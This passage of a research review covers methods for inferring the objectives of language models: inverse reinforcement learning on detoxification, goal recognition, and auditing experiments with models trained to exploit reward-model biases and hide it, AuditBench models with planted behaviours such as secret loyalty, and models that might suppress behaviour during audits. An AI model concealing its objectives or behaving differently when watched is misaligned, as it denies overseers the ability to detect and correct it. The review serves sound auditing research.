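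The last method sorts texts best, with 82.5% accuracy on 10,000 Jigsaw comments against 77.0% for standard maximum entropy. However, it is further from the classifier than either standard method. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels has the smallest distance, but their table shows the opposite. Only the versions that use toxicity labels came closer to the classifier than the standard methods, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective would not have such labels.

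The two measures probably diverge because of how the method handles near-ties. If the classifier scores two harmless sentences almost equally, a faithful reward should too, but failure-aware IRL pushes their scores apart and always requires the trained model's sentence to score higher. This may sharpen the boundary between toxic and non-toxic text while distorting the scores elsewhere. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can treat real ambiguity as error.

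### A probability distribution over rewards

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the inferred reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rewards for the 70M model separated toxic from non-toxic comments about equally well (F1 above 0.80) but assigned them very different values. Some gave large positive rewards to non-toxic text, and others gave large negative rewards to toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because it might reflect the variety of human preferences. But all the rewards came from the same data in a single run, so the differences only reflect how long each reward had been fitted.

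Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, treat the variety as uncertainty to measure. Their method is a form of Bayesian IRL. The reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is the average of the language model's internal representations over the text o. The prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution with mean zero, so that no feature matters more than another at the start. The likelihood is the Boltzmann rule for a choice between two outputs:

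P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·Δφ))

Here o⁺ is the trained model's output, o⁻ is the earlier model's, Δφ is the difference between their features, and the fixed number α has the same role as β.

No simple formula gives the posterior that results, so they approximate it with a normal distribution q in which every weight has its own mean and variance and is independent of the others. They choose the means and variances to maximise

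E[log P(D | θ)] − KL(q, prior)

The first term is large when rewards drawn from q explain the pairs D well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises q for moving away from the prior, so q moves only as far as the data justify.

They split the pairs into five equal rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. After each round they record the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which for independent weights is the sum of the logarithms of their variances. A lower value means a narrower posterior.

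The distribution also lets them split the uncertainty in a prediction into two parts. Suppose an auditor asks whether a text is acceptable, and the average answer over the posterior is 50%. If every plausible reward gives 50%, the text itself is ambiguous, and more data wouldn't help. If half of the plausible rewards give 90% and half give 10%, more data could show which half is right. The total uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in both cases. In the second case, the average entropy of each reward's prediction is 0.33, and the other 0.37 comes from differences between the predictions. Bou and colleagues use this second part, the epistemic uncertainty, to flag texts on which an auditor shouldn't trust the inferred reward.

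They tested the method on six models with up to about a billion parameters, and the inferred rewards generally improved with size. Some of the smallest models gave well-calibrated but uninformative rewards, meaning that the predicted probabilities were honest but hardly distinguished one output from another. Later experiments added Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, and a second task in which the known reward was a model that scores helpfulness:

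| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| F1 on single texts | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| AUC on single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Bou and colleagues added that the framework generalises to helpfulness. The evidence for this is weaker than for toxicity. The AUC was 0.70, a modest success given that guessing would give 0.5, and a model eight times larger did no better. Helpfulness is less uniform than toxicity, and perhaps no single direction in the model's features captures it.

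Their calibration figures also need care, because the accuracy and Brier score they report for the toxicity task with the 1B model can't both describe the same predictions. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, and they report 0.053 on pairs. When the reward puts a pair in the wrong order, the probability of the right order is below one half, so the squared gap is at least 0.25. With 24.8% of pairs in the wrong order, the score would have to be at least 0.062. They rescaled some probabilities before measuring calibration, which may explain the discrepancy.

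### What a narrowing posterior measures

In the experiments, the posterior narrowed in every round, which Bou and colleagues describe as direct evidence that ambiguity was falling. They add that a widening posterior would reveal conflicting data or a badly specified reward. But with their likelihood, an exact fit can never widen. At the maximum of their objective, the variance s² of each weight satisfies

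1/s²(new) = 1/s²(old) + Σ α² · (Δφ)² · E[p(1 − p)]

The sum runs over the pairs in the round. For each pair, Δφ is the difference between the two outputs on that weight's feature, and p is the predicted probability that the trained model's output is preferred. No term can be negative, so the variance can't rise, whatever the pairs contain. Because p(1 − p) is largest at one half, the posterior narrows most on pairs where the reward can't predict which output is preferred. If a coin toss decided which output in each pair counted as preferred, the predictions would stay near one half, and the posterior would narrow faster than with consistent data.

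The comparison between one round and five rounds raises a related problem. Fitting in a single round gave a log-determinant of −196, while fitting in five rounds gave −897. Bou and colleagues conclude that sequential updating effectively eliminates the ambiguity. But Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in batches:

P(θ | D₁, D₂) ∝ P(D₂ | θ) · P(D₁ | θ) · P(θ)

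If both fits used the same pairs, the difference between −196 and −897 must come from the approximation or from the extra optimisation steps that five rounds allow. If the single round used only a fifth of the pairs, the difference could come from the extra data in the five-round fit, but that data didn't help to order pairs. The five-round fit put 75.2% of them in the right order, against 76.0% for the single-round fit. It did better on single texts, with an AUC of 0.83 against 0.80.

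Treating the weights as independent also makes the posterior narrower than it should be. If two features always rise and fall together, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not how the sum divides between them. Suppose both weights start with variance 1 and the data add 100 units of precision to the sum. Each weight then has a variance of about 0.5 in the true posterior but about 0.01 in the independent approximation, as if the data had determined both. The approximation therefore hides ambiguity that the method is meant to reveal, and this matters for language models because their internal features often move together.

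The log-determinant is also hard to compare across models because it sums over all the weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents a text with 2,048 numbers and Llama-3.1-8B with 4,096, so the log-determinants for toxicity come to −0.44 per weight for the smaller model and −0.31 for the larger. If both fits started from a prior of the same width, the larger model's posterior narrowed less per weight, although Bou and colleagues describe its reward as more identifiable.

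Even an exact posterior can narrow around the wrong reward, because as data accumulate it concentrates on whichever reward in the allowed class predicts the pairs best. If a classifier penalises insults aimed at the reader but the available features detect only rude words, the posterior will settle on a penalty for rude words and become more certain of it with every round. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards on fixed features are restrictive and that weak features can hide the structure of the task. But their measure of narrowing can't show when the posterior has settled on the wrong reward, because it measures only how much the remaining candidates differ from each other.

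### Probes with irrelevant keywords

To test whether the uncertainty was useful, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts. They argue that a reward relying on a spurious shortcut would be overconfident on such inputs, whereas a sound reward should become less certain. The variance of the inferred reward distinguished marked outputs from clean ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the average inferred reward and 0.55 to 0.58 for an ordinary toxicity classifier. The classifier is a weak baseline because irrelevant keywords don't make a text toxic.

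They also found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the reward and a text's distance from the training data. The formula for the variance makes a high correlation almost inevitable:

Var[R(o)] = Σ s² · φ(o)², summed over features

Bou and colleagues rescaled the features so that each had an average of zero and the same spread in the training data, so the sum of φ(o)² is a simple measure of how far a text lies from the training average. If every weight had the same variance, as they all do before the method has seen any data, the variance of the inferred reward would be exactly proportional to this sum. Bou and colleagues' distance also accounts for correlations between features, but the result shows that this made little difference. The variance is therefore a sensible warning that a text is unusual, but the distance would give nearly the same warning without any inferred reward.

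The probe doesn't show that the method can find a shortcut that a model has actually learned. To test this, the researchers would have to build a shortcut into the training reward, for example by rewarding any text that contains a certain keyword. They could then check whether the inferred reward also favours the keyword.

### Training a new model on the inferred reward

All three studies also use the inferred reward to train the original model again. If the reward is right, the new model should end up behaving like the one trained on the classifier. Joselowitz and colleagues ran this test with 15 random seeds and measured how often the models produced toxic continuations of prompts from a public collection:

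| Training | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| On the classifier | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| On the inferred reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| On a reward inferred from a badly trained model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

For the 70M model, the inferred reward worked as well as the classifier, and the reward from the badly trained model did harm, so the test can distinguish a good reward from a bad one. The test gives little information for the 410M model, because training on the classifier itself lowered toxicity by only 1.5 points and the results varied by more than a point between seeds.

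Patel and colleagues found a clearer difference with SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. Toxicity fell to about 4% after training on the classifier, 6% on the failure-aware reward and 9% on a standard inferred reward.

Bou and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on the average reward from each of the five rounds. With the reward from round 1, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing broken fragments. One completion from the final checkpoint was just "Edit. And". The rewards from rounds 2 to 5 led to fluent text and reduced toxicity by nearly the same amount as the classifier did.

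Retraining revealed this flaw because reinforcement learning searches for outputs that score well, including ones that neither the earlier nor the later model would have written. The pairs contained no broken fragments, so the inferred reward for such fragments was an extrapolation, and retraining found cases where it was too high. Measuring accuracy on more pairs of ordinary outputs would not have exposed the problem, so an auditor who intends to trust an inferred reward outside the data should run this test or a similar one.

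Success is harder to interpret than failure. When training with a penalty on drift runs to completion, the new model's probability of writing an output is

π(o) ∝ π₀(o) · exp(R(o)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. Two rewards lead to exactly the same model only if they differ by a constant for each prompt. Retraining could therefore be a very demanding test, if the researchers compared the probabilities that the two new models give to a wide range of texts.

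In practice, they mainly compared toxicity rates, and many different rewards lower toxicity. A reward for bland sentences would do so, as would a toxicity classifier trained on other data. If an unrelated classifier led to the same fall, the result would show only that the inferred reward penalises toxicity in some form. None of the three papers reports such a comparison. Bou and colleagues also tracked the average reward and the drift from the starting model, which followed similar curves under both rewards after round 1. This is further evidence that the two rewards push the model towards similar kinds of text during training. But it does not show what the audited model would do in situations where its own learned objective disagrees with the classifier.

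### Objectives that nobody was looking for

The researchers trained the models to avoid toxicity, chose prompts to provoke it, and mostly scored the inferred rewards on whether they detected it. These experiments therefore can't show whether the methods would find an objective that nobody had in mind. But the Alignment Auditor's results suggest that the inferred rewards capture more than toxicity.

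Before training, Bou and colleagues' models produced toxic text between 12% and 26% of the time, even on high-risk prompts. So in about three quarters of the pairs or more, neither output was toxic. A reward that only recognised toxic text would order at most 26% of the pairs correctly and guess on the others, for a total of about

0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63

The inferred reward for Llama-3.2-1B ordered 75% of the pairs. The difference could come from degrees of toxicity, because the classifier gives a continuous score and the training also pushed mildly rude text towards politeness. It could also come from side effects of training, such as a shift towards certain topics or phrases. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by taking pairs whose outputs get the same classifier score and checking whether the inferred reward still favours the trained model's output.

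If it did, they would still have to work out what else the reward was responding to. Joselowitz and colleagues argue that a linear reward is easy to read because each feature has a clear meaning to humans. That would be true of features such as sentiment or the number of slurs, but their features were the model's internal representations, whose individual numbers have no labels. An auditor with 2,048 unlabelled weights could score many texts and look for a pattern among the highest, but she would find only patterns she could recognise. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* warns that methods with a fixed list of criteria can miss "unknown unknowns", and avoids the problem by having a language model propose objectives in words.

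Patel and colleagues say that a reward fitted to detoxification data may not capture the model's broader preferences. An auditor could collect pairs on many subjects, but they found that the inferred reward gets worse as informative pairs become scarcer. Retraining a model on the inferred reward might help, because it exaggerates whatever that reward favours, including things nobody thought to check. The broken fragments, for example, appeared without anyone searching for them. They came from a fault in the inferred reward, since the trained model wrote coherent text, so the auditor would have to check whether the audited model shares any oddity that retraining brings out.

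A fairer test would hide the training reward from the people inferring it, and would sometimes add a second reward component unrelated to the obvious one. The auditing game in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* comes closer to this.

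## Experiments on identifying assigned or hidden goals

In the toxicity studies, the people inferring the reward already knew what it was. In other experiments, one person gives an agent a goal, an observer who doesn't know the goal tries to infer it from the agent's behaviour, and an examiner compares the answer with the assigned goal. The examiner can then count right and wrong answers. But the agent may not have adopted the goal it was assigned, so a careful experiment also checks that the agent behaves as that goal implies.

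### Four motivations and nine belief systems

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule had the language model Llama 3.1-8B play characters in a text-based dungeon. Each character's prompt gave it one of four motivations and one of nine belief systems, making 36 profiles. The motivations were wealth, safety, wanderlust (seeing as much as possible) and speed (using few turns). The belief systems were the "alignments" of Dungeons & Dragons, which combine a moral stance (good, neutral or evil) with an attitude to rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic).

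The characters had to find their way through 100 rooms to an exit. In 81% of the rooms they met a situation that tested their values, such as an official offering them corrupt power, and in 15% they found an object to take or leave. A heavy golden idol, for example, suits a character who wants wealth but slows down one who wants speed.

Neural-network classifiers were trained on games with known profiles and then tested on identifying the profile in unseen games. Their input at each step included descriptions of the room and encounter, the character's chosen action and position, and a question that the character had to ask about its surroundings before acting. The prompt told characters not to mention their profile directly, but the questions often revealed it. For example, "Can I tell what that scepter is worth from here?" points clearly to wealth. The classifiers' input therefore included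 more than actions, but not the reasons that characters gave for their choices.

The classifiers identified the motivation 98% to 100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For belief systems, where guessing would give 11%, the best recurrent network (which reads a game one step at a time) reached 24%, and a transformer, which can relate distant steps to each other, reached 34%. The classifiers recovered 1.95 of the 2 bits of information needed to pick out one motivation among four, but only 0.52 of the 3.17 bits needed to pick out a belief system.

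Starace and Soule explain the gap by noting that many different outlooks can produce the same action. A character who wants wealth keeps taking valuable things, which shows up in simple counts. A character who helps a stranger may be acting from duty, compassion, respect for a rule or a wish to keep things in balance. Harmful acts are more distinctive, so the transformer recognised 59% of the chaotic evil characters but only 23% of the lawful neutral ones. It tended to label unclear cases "true neutral", and only 23% of those labels were correct. Starace and Soule compare the difficulty of telling outlooks apart to reward ambiguity in IRL.

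Some of the gap comes from the test's design. The scoring scheme sometimes gives neighbouring belief systems identical ratings for the same encounter, so characters with different labels had no reason to act differently there. The four motivations, in contrast, favour different treatment of many objects. Starace and Soule accept that their neutral categories may be vague by design. The experiment is good evidence that an observer can tell goals apart when they call for different actions in the situations tested, but weaker evidence that motivations are generally easier to infer than values.

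Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one published example, a warden offers a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners, and the character reports the abuse to higher authorities. The scoring scheme gives this action 0.9 out of 1 for fitting the profile. Starace and Soule write that such behaviour is widespread in their data and probably reflects the safety training of the underlying model. They kept only games that scored at least 0.7 for staying in character, but this filter uses the same scores, so it can't remove cases like this one.

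They then applied the classifiers, without retraining, to games played by three other language models:

| Model playing the characters | Motivation identified | Belief system identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (used in training) | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11% |

The classifiers still recognised wealth almost every time, but they recognised safety in at most 21% of the games. A difference in style probably explains much of this. The 70B model's questions averaged 40 words, compared with 14 for the original model. In a small blind comparison, however, the 70B model played its characters about as faithfully as the others did.

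The near-perfect figure therefore measures how well a classifier can learn how one model acts out four prompts. A classifier trained on each new model might do just as well, but it would need labelled games from that model. An auditor could produce these games by prompting the model with known goals, but this assumes that the model pursues its own goals in the same way as goals from a prompt.

### Recognising a destination from part of a path

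Goal recognition is an established field with a similar task, which is to identify an agent's goal from part of its path and a list of possible goals. Many of its methods assume that the agent plans well. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) shows how this assumption can mislead an observer, using the example of a person who walks from home either to a shop or to work. Two routes to the shop are equally short, but she always takes the one through a park to the north. If she sets off east, she is probably going to work. An observer who assumes only that she takes a shortest route would think both destinations equally likely.

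Their method starts with recordings of the agent pursuing each goal on the list. For each goal g, it trains a policy π_g to imitate those recordings. It then compares a new partial path of T steps with what each policy would have done:

score(g) = −(1/T) Σ ‖π_g(s_t) − a_t‖²

Here a_t is the agent's actual action in state s_t, and the method picks the goal with the highest score. The recordings replace the assumed planner because they show how this agent behaves when it has each goal, so its habits and mistakes count as evidence about its goal.

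The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, on a small grid with six candidate goals. The assumed-planner method learns the best behaviour for each goal by reinforcement learning. The imitation method is the version of GRAIL that learns each policy with GAIL. The inefficient agent turned around needlessly before every move.

| Share of path seen | Efficient agent, assumed planner | Efficient agent, imitation | Inefficient agent, assumed planner | Inefficient agent, imitation |
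|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

With only two or four candidates and an efficient agent, the assumed planner usually did slightly better, as we would expect when its assumption is true. Imitation had its largest advantage when the agent had a habit like the walker's, identifying the goal perfectly from 20% of the path while the assumed planner scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Elhadad and colleagues designed this test so that the habit separated the two paths at the first step. The result therefore shows the most that knowing an agent's habits can add.

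Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, also tested their method on agents it had not met in training. They simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences and might wrongly believe that some destinations were closed. A neural network received ten of the pedestrian's earlier walks, the five most recent ones and the beginning of the current one. It estimated the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then combined these estimates with the current path to predict the destination. Top-1 accuracy is the share of walks for which its first choice was correct:

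| Share of path seen | Pedestrians met in training | New pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.9% | 11.7% |
| 30% | 24.1% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 36.3% | 36.1% |
| 70% | 45.5% | 46.0% |
| 90% | 58.5% | 60.4% |
| 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |

Guessing would be right 4% of the time. The network lost accuracy at the end because it averages over all the steps of a path, which gives the last one little weight. For comparison, Doering and colleagues wrote a program that applies Bayes' rule with a good model of how the pedestrians move. On pedestrians met in training, the program reached 93% accuracy with the whole path but only 35% with half of it. The network's low accuracy at the halfway point is therefore probably due to how little half a path reveals, but the gap between the network and the program at the end is a weakness of the network.

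The network did as well on new pedestrians as on familiar ones. This is encouraging, but the new pedestrians differed only in their preferences. They used the same map and the same rule for choosing routes, so the planner the network had learned still applied. Starace and Soule's results fell when the model playing the characters changed, which is more like a change of planner.

Doering and colleagues also found beliefs harder to recover than goals, although the beliefs they studied were factual ones about which places are open. The network got 76% of these beliefs right. However, no pedestrian believed that more than five of the 24 places were closed, so always answering "open" would have been right at least 79% of the time. For the places that a pedestrian believed to be closed, the F1 score was only 0.33. Removing the belief estimates from the network changed its accuracy on destinations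 by less than one percentage point.

They then tested whether the estimates could predict behaviour after the pedestrian's goals or beliefs changed. Halfway through a walk, they edited the network's estimate of what the pedestrian wanted or believed, and made the same edit to the simulated pedestrian. The network's top prediction matched the pedestrian's new destination between 6% and 22% of the time. The new destination was partly random, so even a perfect observer would often have been wrong. Still, the result suggests that a network can identify an agent's current goals fairly well but be poor at predicting what the agent would do if its goals or beliefs were different.

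Nothing in these agents' training or prompts rewarded them for misleading an observer.

### A model trained to hide its objective

In Anthropic's auditing game, four human teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained it to exploit biases in the reward models used for RLHF and to conceal this. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it so that others could test auditing methods on it.

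The researchers trained the model in three stages. First, they trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that end with film recommendations. Second, they sampled several answers to each prompt, counted how many biases each answer exploited, and trained the model to prefer the answers that exploited the most. Third, they used an automated questioner to try to get the model to reveal its objective, and trained the model to prefer answers that didn't reveal it. Concealment fits the objective because one of the documented biases was strongly against answers that admit flaws in RLHF.

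The researchers also checked whether the model had adopted the objective. They kept five biases out of the second stage, and afterwards the model exploited these more often too, even though it had never been rewarded for doing so and had learned about them only from the documents. This makes it more plausible that the model had learned to do what reward models like, and not just a list of separate habits.

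An auditor who saw only the answers would notice that the model recommends films, writes whole numbers with a decimal point, puts population figures in brackets after country names and encourages people to vote. A reward with one feature for each of these oddities would fit the behaviour very well. But an auditor could not tell from it that the oddities are all connected to reward models, and so could not use it to predict how the model would respond to a newly documented bias in reward models.

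Marks and colleagues got some information from the model by using it in ways its concealment training had not covered. When it wrote the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about reward-model biases, compared with 11.4% when it continued a third-person text about the assistant. In the replication, both techniques worked well before the third stage of training and almost never afterwards. The automated questioner also failed, even when the researchers told it what the model was hiding.

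When these techniques work, it is because the model has read descriptions of the biases and can repeat them. They don't infer an objective from a pattern of choices, so their success would be little evidence of whether IRL could find the same objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the replica with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into many separate features. One feature was active when the model recommended films, added needless decimals or encouraged people to vote, and also on the documents about biases. This could have shown an auditor the connection, which can't be seen from the answers alone. But in the original Llama model the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers already knew which words were exploiting a bias. They are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

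### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

One hidden objective is too few to compare auditing methods reliably. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides 56 test models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four different ways. Some behaviours are habits, such as flattery and self-promotion, while others are closer to goals, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country.

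To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on conversations in which an assistant displayed it, or on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests that had found it. They then trained the model not to confess. The milder method used examples of evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. In separate tests, every model displayed its behaviour more often than ordinary Llama did.

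The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model it was investigating and sometimes use an extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a classifier judged that at least one guess described the planted behaviour.

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
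| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Many answers whose opening words a helper model wrote | 51.6% |
| Many user messages written by the tested model | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of raw text, without the chat format | 58.0% |

Allowing ten guesses makes these figures higher than they would be with one. An investigator that always submitted the same ten familiar failings, without talking to the model, would succeed 29% of the time if those guesses happened to match four of the 14 behaviours. The figures for single behaviours are therefore more informative than the average. With chat alone, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. Adding the collected conversations raised the second figure to 41 of 64, probably because this tendency shows up over several turns.

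How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as which tool the investigator used. With the raw-text tool, the investigator succeeded in 87% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, and in 83% with the stronger one. On conversation-trained models, the best tools helped only modestly, and the stronger concealment training removed most of the gain. Before any concealment training, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for conversation-trained models, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work.

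Access to the models' activations helped less than the best prompting tools. On document-trained models with the milder concealment training, tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On conversation-trained models, the rate stayed at about 34%. Some behaviours showed large gains, however. One tool, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised the detection of opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88% on one group of models.

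Investigators often missed the answer even when a tool's output contained it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that investigators used good tools only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat, followed false leads, or mistook the planted behaviour for an incidental quirk. A stronger investigator might therefore get more out of the same tools.

### From planted goals to goals that arise in training

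These experiments would be most useful to auditors if the success rates carried over to goals that nobody planted. One reason to doubt that they do is that a classifier with four motivations or six destinations must choose one of them even if the truth is something else. Suppose an agent is heading for a square that isn't one of the six. Its path might have a probability of one in a million under the nearest listed goal and one in a billion under each of the others. If all six were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the nearest one a probability of 99.5%, even though the path might have had a probability of one in a hundred under the true goal.

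The observer could notice that the true goal is missing from the list by checking whether any listed goal explains the path well, not just which explains it best. The comparison between agents and devices in the CoinRun work serves a similar purpose because it includes an explanation that involves no goal. Elhadad and colleagues list the closed set of goals as a limitation and suggest methods for detecting unfamiliar goals.

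AuditBench is closer to a real audit in that the investigator doesn't get a list to choose from. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also avoids a fixed list by having a language model write programs that could explain an agent's path, though it uses them to predict actions and not to name goals. In both cases, the answers are still limited to what a language model proposes. People also chose the planted behaviours and described them in ordinary words. Goals that arise in training might be harder to put into words, so even a good investigator might not propose them.

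The second problem is that planting a goal can leave traces that make it easier to find. Training a model on documents that describe a behaviour teaches it to talk about that behaviour, and the tools that did best on document-trained models are good at eliciting such text. A goal that arises from reinforcement learning would usually come without a written description. Conversation-trained models are probably a better guide to such goals, and investigators did much worse on them. Even these models learned from clear demonstrations of a single behaviour that was chosen to be recognisable.

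The training method also affects what a model learns, even when the intended goal is the same. In the replication, training on contrasting pairs of answers was more effective at teaching the model to exploit held-out biases than training only on the high-scoring answers. A developer would therefore have been wrong to assume that both methods had planted the same objective.

CoinRun is a more natural case, because nobody intended to train an agent that moves right and ignores the coin. Langosco and colleagues knew which feature of the training levels to change, but someone auditing a large language model may not know which features always occurred together in its training, and so may not know which ones to vary.

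The third difference concerns agents that may know someone is watching. Starace and Soule note that a character who behaves neutrally may be neutral, may be hiding its values, or may never have met a situation that brought them out. Their characters had no reason to hide their values. The filter for staying in character would also have discarded many games in which a character did so, because its actions wouldn't have fit its profile. Starace and Soule expect accuracy to fall substantially against agents that try to avoid detection, but they did not test any.

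The AuditBench models deny having their hidden behaviours but still display them, so an investigator who creates the right situation can see the behaviours. A model that recognised audits could instead suppress its hidden behaviour during an audit. Its observers would then be in the same position as the developers who had always monitored their coding agent, and who could not use its past behaviour to rule out anything it might do unmonitored.

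One planted behaviour comes close to this. The model gives only positive, enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everybody else, so investigators who don't mention Anthropic won't see the behaviour. In one successful run, the investigator had the model write user messages, some of which began by introducing the user as an Anthropic researcher. When the investigator sent these messages back, the difference in treatment became obvious. The method worked because the training conversations had included such users and the model could reproduce them. A model that learned to recognise audits from subtler signs might not write those signs into its messages, and even if it did, an investigator would have no reason to treat them as a clue.

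## Fitting preferences to language models whose objectives are unknown

In an ordinary audit, nobody has planted a goal in the model, so auditors cannot check fitted preferences against a known objective. They can still test whether the preferences predict the model's answers to more questions of the same kind, and its behaviour when the task changes. Several groups have fitted preferences to widely used language models. So far, these preferences have predicted answers to the same kind of question well, but behaviour on other tasks much less well.

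### From pairwise choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked it to answer "A" or "B" for the state of the world it would prefer. They asked every question in both orders, since a model may favour option A whatever it describes, and used the answers to estimate how often the model picks one outcome over the other.

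They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a number that varies from one answer to the next. The utility of outcome x has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is therefore

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

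where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it picks x only 69% of the time. The fit consists of the means and variances that best match the observed choices. This is another noisy planner, close to the Boltzmann rule but with a separate noise level for each outcome. The zero point and the units are again arbitrary, so only relative utilities have any meaning.

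With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so an algorithm chose which ones to ask about. It favoured pairs with close fitted utilities and outcomes it had rarely compared.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of 23 models and found that preferences become more coherent as models grow. Random answers would produce a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. In larger models, the fitted utilities also predicted test choices more accurately, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Simple probes could also predict the utilities from the activations of large models. Mazeika and colleagues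 conclude that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense".

Some of the fitted values were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve for each country, with N the number of people saved:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

If two countries have the same slope a but b is 2.3a higher for one, one life there is worth as much as ten in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These rates are inferred from the curves, not stated by GPT-4o, and Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference if asked outright.

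The results are good evidence that a single ranking accounts for most of a large model's answers, but they don't show that the model would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. If a model always chose the outcome that came first in the alphabet, its choices would also contain no cycles and a utility function would fit them perfectly, but we wouldn't conclude that the model had a goal of bringing those outcomes about. Even the museum question is hypothetical, and the model's answer has no consequences.

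The question format is another worry. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) criticise the heavy reliance on forced choices between two options, and argue that the way researchers elicit preferences affects the measured gap between the values a model endorses and the choices it makes in context. A model with no preference between the options must still pick one. Mazeika and colleagues' design can detect some of this indifference, because the model's choice may change when the options are swapped, but a weak association with one option would still look like a preference.

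Instability is a smaller problem. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, utilities fitted to a model's choices between tasks correlated at 0.94 with utilities from three independent repeats. The model strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests.

### Revealed-preference tests

Researchers have also applied Afriat's theorem, the microeconomic test that Krishnamurthy borrows, to language models. The theorem's exact condition is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Suppose an agent bought basket x when it could have afforded basket y, or a chain of such choices links x to y. GARP then requires that x cost at least as much as y at the prices the agent faced when it bought y.

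Real choices often break the rule slightly, so researchers also measure by how much. Suppose an agent has $10 a week for apples and bread:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What the agent buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

In each week the agent could have had the other week's basket and kept $2, so its choices contradict each other. If we count a basket as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of the budget, the contradiction disappears. The agent's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is therefore 0.8, and an agent that satisfies GARP scores 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses representation theorems like Afriat's to evaluate models without labelled answers, which makes the theorems attractive when nobody knows a model's objective. It also warns that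 the CCEI can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP, if a budget comparison holds with exact equality.

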